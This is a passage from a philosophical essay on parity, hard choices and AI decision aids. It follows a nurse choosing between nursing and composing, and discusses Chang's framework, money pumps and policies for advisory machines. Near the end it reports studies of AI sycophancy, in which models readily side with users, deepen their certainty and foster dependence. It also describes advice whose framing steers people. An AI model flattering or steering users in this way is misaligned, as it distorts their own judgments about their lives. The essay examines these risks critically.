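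Wang overstates the importance of the first half of this reply. If Ana wants advice, it hardly matters whether the chatbot is really deliberating, as long as it reliably distinguishes her choice from easier ones. There is little evidence that language models can do this. Wang reviewed studies of how they respond to dilemmas and found none that separated hard cases from cases of equality or uncertainty.

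Some experiments give reason for caution about a model's advice. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to several models and to people. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and most of them also leaned towards answering "no". Rewording a question so that "no" meant the opposite could therefore reverse a model's advice. An adviser who had recognised that neither option was better would answer "neither" both times.

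In *Dropouts in Confidence* (2026), Kwon and colleagues gave 32 openly available models versions of the trolley problem, in which saving some people means letting others die. When they switched off random parts of a model while it answered, it became less confident and its answers came closer to people's. This suggests that the models had been overconfident. But becoming less confident isn't the same as recognising that two options are on a par.

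Wang also objects that Chang hasn't explained why machines need to recognise hard choices, since nobody asked this of ordinary software, and that she defines hard choices in terms of reasons, which no computer responds to. The second objection seems mistaken to me. A machine could represent how Ana's reasons compare without acting on reasons itself, just as a thermometer measures temperature without feeling warm. The first objection is fair, and Wang supplies much of the answer. People use AI for a wider range of decisions than they gave to older software, and they supervise it less closely. And if people agree that several ways of weighing their values are permissible, a machine that must use only one of them does not share their values.

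### Chang's Parity Framework

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!* (2024), proposes that machines which make choices for people should recognise when a choice is hard. Some researchers think that machines should only inform people's decisions, but she thinks it is too late for that, since algorithms already decide what news people read and whether they get a mortgage. According to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), she wants machines to have four possible outputs instead of three. A machine should be able to find one option better, worse or equally good, or hand the decision to a person, who can commit or drift.

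She also objects to the inputs machines are given, which are usually measurable proxies for the good that designers want them to find. *Aligning AI with Human Values* (Chang 2025, a workshop draft) gives the example of an Amazon recruitment system that judged candidates by their resemblance to people the company had already hired, most of whom were men, and marked down CVs that mentioned a women's chess club. A careers program for Ana might make a similar mistake if it judged how good a job is by how long people stay in it, since many people stay because they have a mortgage.

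Chang wants machines to process value judgments directly, such as the judgment that a candidate is a creative colleague. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports her view that such systems would have to be "small AI". In her draft, this means a separate algorithm for each kind of choice in which the same values matter, so choosing a nurse for a ward and choosing a student for a conservatory would need different algorithms. This would prevent some crude errors, but somebody still has to make the judgments, and their mistakes will carry over into the machine's results. In Ana's case, most of the relevant judgments are her own.

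The framework is most distinctive in what the machine does when it finds a hard choice. In the draft's example, a hiring committee learns that two candidates are on a par, one more productive and the other a more creative colleague. If the committee commits to productivity, the machine makes the smallest change to its weights that puts the productive candidate ahead, and keeps the change for later decisions. If the committee drifts, the machine records the committee's choice for this occasion and continues to treat similar cases as hard.

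Suppose Ana is comparing S+ with M and commits to music. M beats S+ only if the weight on service is below about 0.45, so the machine drops the weights above that. S, with a service score of 8, was previously on a par with M, but a nursing life now needs a service score of at least 9.1 to compete with M. If a slightly better ward than S comes up next year, the machine won't suggest that she reconsider.

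That is helpful if she has committed, but the machine may be wrong about whether she has. Suppose instead that Ana stays on the ward because she is on next month's roster, and the machine treats this as a commitment to nursing. It drops the weights that favour music and stops telling her about the conservatory. She then has even less occasion to think about music, and each further year on the ward looks like confirmation that she has committed. Chang describes a version of this problem in which a committee deceives the machine about its commitment, and the machine then flags the wrong cases as hard. But Ana could mislead the machine without deceit, because she may not know whether she has committed or drifted. A safer design would ask her again from time to time, using the original weights.

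Chang and the roboticist Nick Hawes lead a project to build such systems, which the UK's AI Security Institute lists among its grants. According to the University of Oxford's *The Parity Model*, the team includes the logician Kit Fine, and recruitment is one of the project's main areas.

### Could the machine commit instead?

If asking a person is slow, a designer might want the machine to settle hard choices itself. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* (2022) that robots cannot do this in Chang's sense, because they have no will to put behind an option. A robot may do one thing rather than another, but unlike a person's promise or commitment, this cannot give anyone a reason.

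Designers might try to commit on the robot's behalf by programming it always to favour, say, productivity. Laitinen and Sahlgren reply that the robot then no longer recognises the choice as hard, and that new hard choices appear elsewhere, for example when the other candidate improves. They also doubt that designers have the standing to settle such matters in advance. Only the members of a meeting can make its decisions, and someone who rigs the voting machine exercises power over the meeting without deciding for it. This seems right about Ana, since an engineer who has never met her can't commit her to music. Even if a machine had a will, its commitments would be its own.

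Laitinen and Sahlgren are less convincing when they argue that parity would make the data unmanageably complex. Parity isn't transitive, so they think designers would have to record how each pair of options compares, which means 499,500 pairs for a thousand options. But with the panel of scores, two numbers for each life and a range of weights are enough to determine which of Ana's lives are on a par. Their worry applies only if parity doesn't follow any such pattern.

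Wang considers machines that could change their own objectives, as people sometimes do when they deliberate. Such a machine might settle hard choices somewhat as a person does, and he thinks this might matter if we ever want to hold machines accountable for their choices. But it might also change its objectives in ways nobody wanted, and its decisions would be harder to explain. Ana doesn't need to accept these risks, since the decision is about her life and she can make it herself.

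A machine can't always ask a person to make a hard choice. A self-driving car may face many small hard choices about how to distribute risk on the road, and Wang points out that handing each one to the driver would be dangerous. Chang accepts that her approach may make AI too slow for some uses. She thinks people should be reluctant to use AI where hard choices are very common, though a machine might skip those that make little difference. But the car's choices do make a difference and can't wait, so its designers would probably have to choose a policy beforehand and defend it publicly.

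Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* argues that whether to delegate a decision depends on how the options relate, not on how much is at stake. Both seem to matter. How the options relate determines whether a machine could find the better one for a person, while the stakes determine whether the choice is worth interrupting them for. A satnav can pick between two routes home that are on a par because too little is at stake to interrupt the driver.

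### Swapping down

Picking between options on a par becomes risky when one choice follows another. Suppose a program manages Ana's applications and treats "on a par" as meaning that either option will do. It accepts a place at a conservatory (M) for her, since M isn't worse than S+. A year later it accepts a job on an understaffed ward (S), since S isn't worse than M. She ends up with S, a worse ward than S+, where she started.

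If the program tosses a coin whenever two options are on a par, Ana ends up with S instead of S+ one time in four. A program with a thousand clients like Ana would leave about 250 of them worse off for no benefit. An unscrupulous agency could do more damage by charging to move Ana from S back to S+. If the fee is small enough, S+ is still better than S, so the program pays. The agency can then offer M and S again and collect the fee each time Ana returns to S. Decision theorists call this a *money pump*.

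One remedy is to give the program a single weight. At 0.5 it would turn down the conservatory, and at 0.42 it would accept the place and later turn down the understaffed ward. Ana avoids the understaffed ward either way, but the program no longer treats her possible lives as on a par.

If a program knows the offers in advance, it can keep the range of weights and compare whole plans. It rules out moving to M and then to S, because that leads to a worse result than staying in S+, but it still allows Ana to stay in S+ or to move to M and remain there. The program can't always do this, because nobody can foresee every job offer.

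In *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley defended the rule that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. To follow it, a program only has to remember the options it has turned down. After giving up S+ for M, it would refuse S. This is probably the best remedy for a program, but the program should drop the rule when one of a person's remaining options has become better than the other. Suppose the conservatory loses its best teachers, and Ana's creation score in M falls from 8 to 5. S is then better than M at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so she should take it. But both lives are now worse than S+, so the rule forbids both staying in M and switching to S.

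Bewley's model of incomplete preferences includes another remedy, which he called *inertia*, where a person keeps what she has unless something better comes along. Inertia would stop Ana's program from swapping at all. But it would also keep her in nursing for as long as the alternatives were on a par with it, just because she was a nurse when she installed the program.

Chang's defence of the freedom to take such a loss covers Ana if she changes course herself, but not a program that changes course for her, because the program isn't exercising her freedom and the swaps only leave her with a worse ward.

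### What the machine should do for Ana

Suppose the machine has a good panel of scores, some favoring S and others M. The conservatory has a place for her. The machine could choose for her, toss a coin, wait, tell her what it has found, or arrange for her to try music while keeping the option to go back. How good each policy is depends partly on why the choice is hard, and the machine may not have that information.

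| Policy | If the lives are on a par | If one life is better and nobody knows which |
|---|---|---|
| Choose for her | She gets a good life that she didn't commit to | It may be the wrong life |
| Toss a coin | She gets a good life that she didn't commit to | It is the wrong life half the time |
| Wait | She remains a nurse while music becomes less attractive | She learns more, though mostly about nursing |
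| Inform her | She can commit, but the presentation may steer her | She may notice something that settles it |
| Arrange a trial | She keeps both options open for longer, but the trial may change her | She learns more about the life she tries |

Choosing for Ana may be a mistake even if both lives are good. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang compares a machine that does this to well-meaning parents who decide what their child should become. The career they choose may be a good one, but a person who always follows such advice becomes who her parents wanted. A machine might also do this to many people at once. If it used the same weight of 0.5 for every nurse in Ana's position, it would send all of them to the better-staffed ward, and none would become a composer. None of them would have a bad life, but the machine would have replaced many different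 decisions with one.

A machine that tosses a coin at least avoids sending everyone the same way. Chang allows a coin toss in a hard choice only for reasons unrelated to how the options compare, such as a lack of time. Wang disagrees about small choices, such as whether to spend a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but agrees that a coin often doesn't suit a choice like the one Sartre's student faced. Ana isn't short of time, and she can toss a coin herself if she wants to leave her career to chance.

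#### Waiting

Ana's options change while she waits, though Yudkowsky's rule of leaving options open may make waiting look cautious. Suppose each year of delay lowers M's creation score by half a point, because she will have less time to learn and write. S loses nothing, since she is already doing it. The two lives are still on a par after three years, but after four, M scores 4.8 even at the weight that favours it most, below S's 5.0.

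| Years of waiting | S at *w* = 0.4 | M at *w* = 0.4 | What the panel finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | Hard choice |
| 3 | 5.0 | 5.1 | Hard choice |
| 4 | 5.0 | 4.8 | S is better |

If a machine waited for Ana to make up her mind, it could then truthfully tell her that nursing was the better life, but its silence would have helped make that true. If it knows that an option is fading, it should tell her roughly when the choice will close, and it can try to delay this by asking the conservatory to defer her place.

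#### Informing her

If the machine informs Ana, it has to present the facts in some order and wording. Goodman cites the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who found that people often construct their preferences when asked about them, so equivalent questions can get different answers. This matters more when options are on a par than when one is clearly better. A flattering description won't persuade most people to choose H, but it could easily decide between M and S, and Ana might then put her will behind whichever feature the machine happened to mention last.

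People seem to act on what chatbots tell them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, by Luettgau and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom, some of whom talked to the language model GPT-4o for twenty minutes about their health, career or relationships. Three-quarters of those who talked to it later reported that they had followed its advice. Some of them may have been planning to do what the model recommended anyway, so the trial doesn't show how many decisions the advice changed.

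An earlier experiment gives better evidence that advice changes people's judgments. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl (2023) showed people an argument by ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Readers' judgments moved towards the argument they had seen, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them. So Ana could sincerely say that the machine hadn't swayed her and still be wrong.

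Chatbots can also make people surer of what they already think. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with models that readily took their side. Those people became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Such a model may encourage Ana to compose if she asks after a good concert, and to nurse if she asks after a good shift, and she could mistake its agreement for a discovery about herself.

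The machine can reduce these effects, though it can't remove them. It could ask Ana to describe both lives in her own words before it describes them. It could ask itself her question both ways, "Should I leave nursing?" and "Should I stay in nursing?", and discard any advice that depends on the wording. It should also be careful about calling the two lives "on a par", because if one is better, Ana might stop looking for the reason. She would learn more if the machine told her which considerations favour each life, how heavily service would have to count for nursing to be the better choice, and what new information might change the result.

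#### Arranging a trial

The machine might help Ana get a year's leave from the ward and a deferred place at the conservatory. She would lose less by waiting this way than by only gathering information, because she would spend the year composing and could still go back to the ward. If her choice is hard partly because she doesn't know enough, the year would also give her evidence. For example, she might find that she can't bear to work alone.

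A trial begins to change the person who judges it, so the machine could keep the first stretch short and ask Ana to write down beforehand what would count as the trial going badly. A trial also can't fully test either of her ideals, because both involve committing herself to something, and she hasn't done that while she is on leave with a job to return to. If the year feels half-hearted, the reason may be music itself or the fact that she is only trying it, and she may not be able to tell which.

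Extending the leave would answer some of her doubts, but the hospital won't hold her post indefinitely, and she would be an older student. The machine could therefore agree on a date with her at the start, after which it would arrange another extension only if she asked for it and could name something she still expected to find out.
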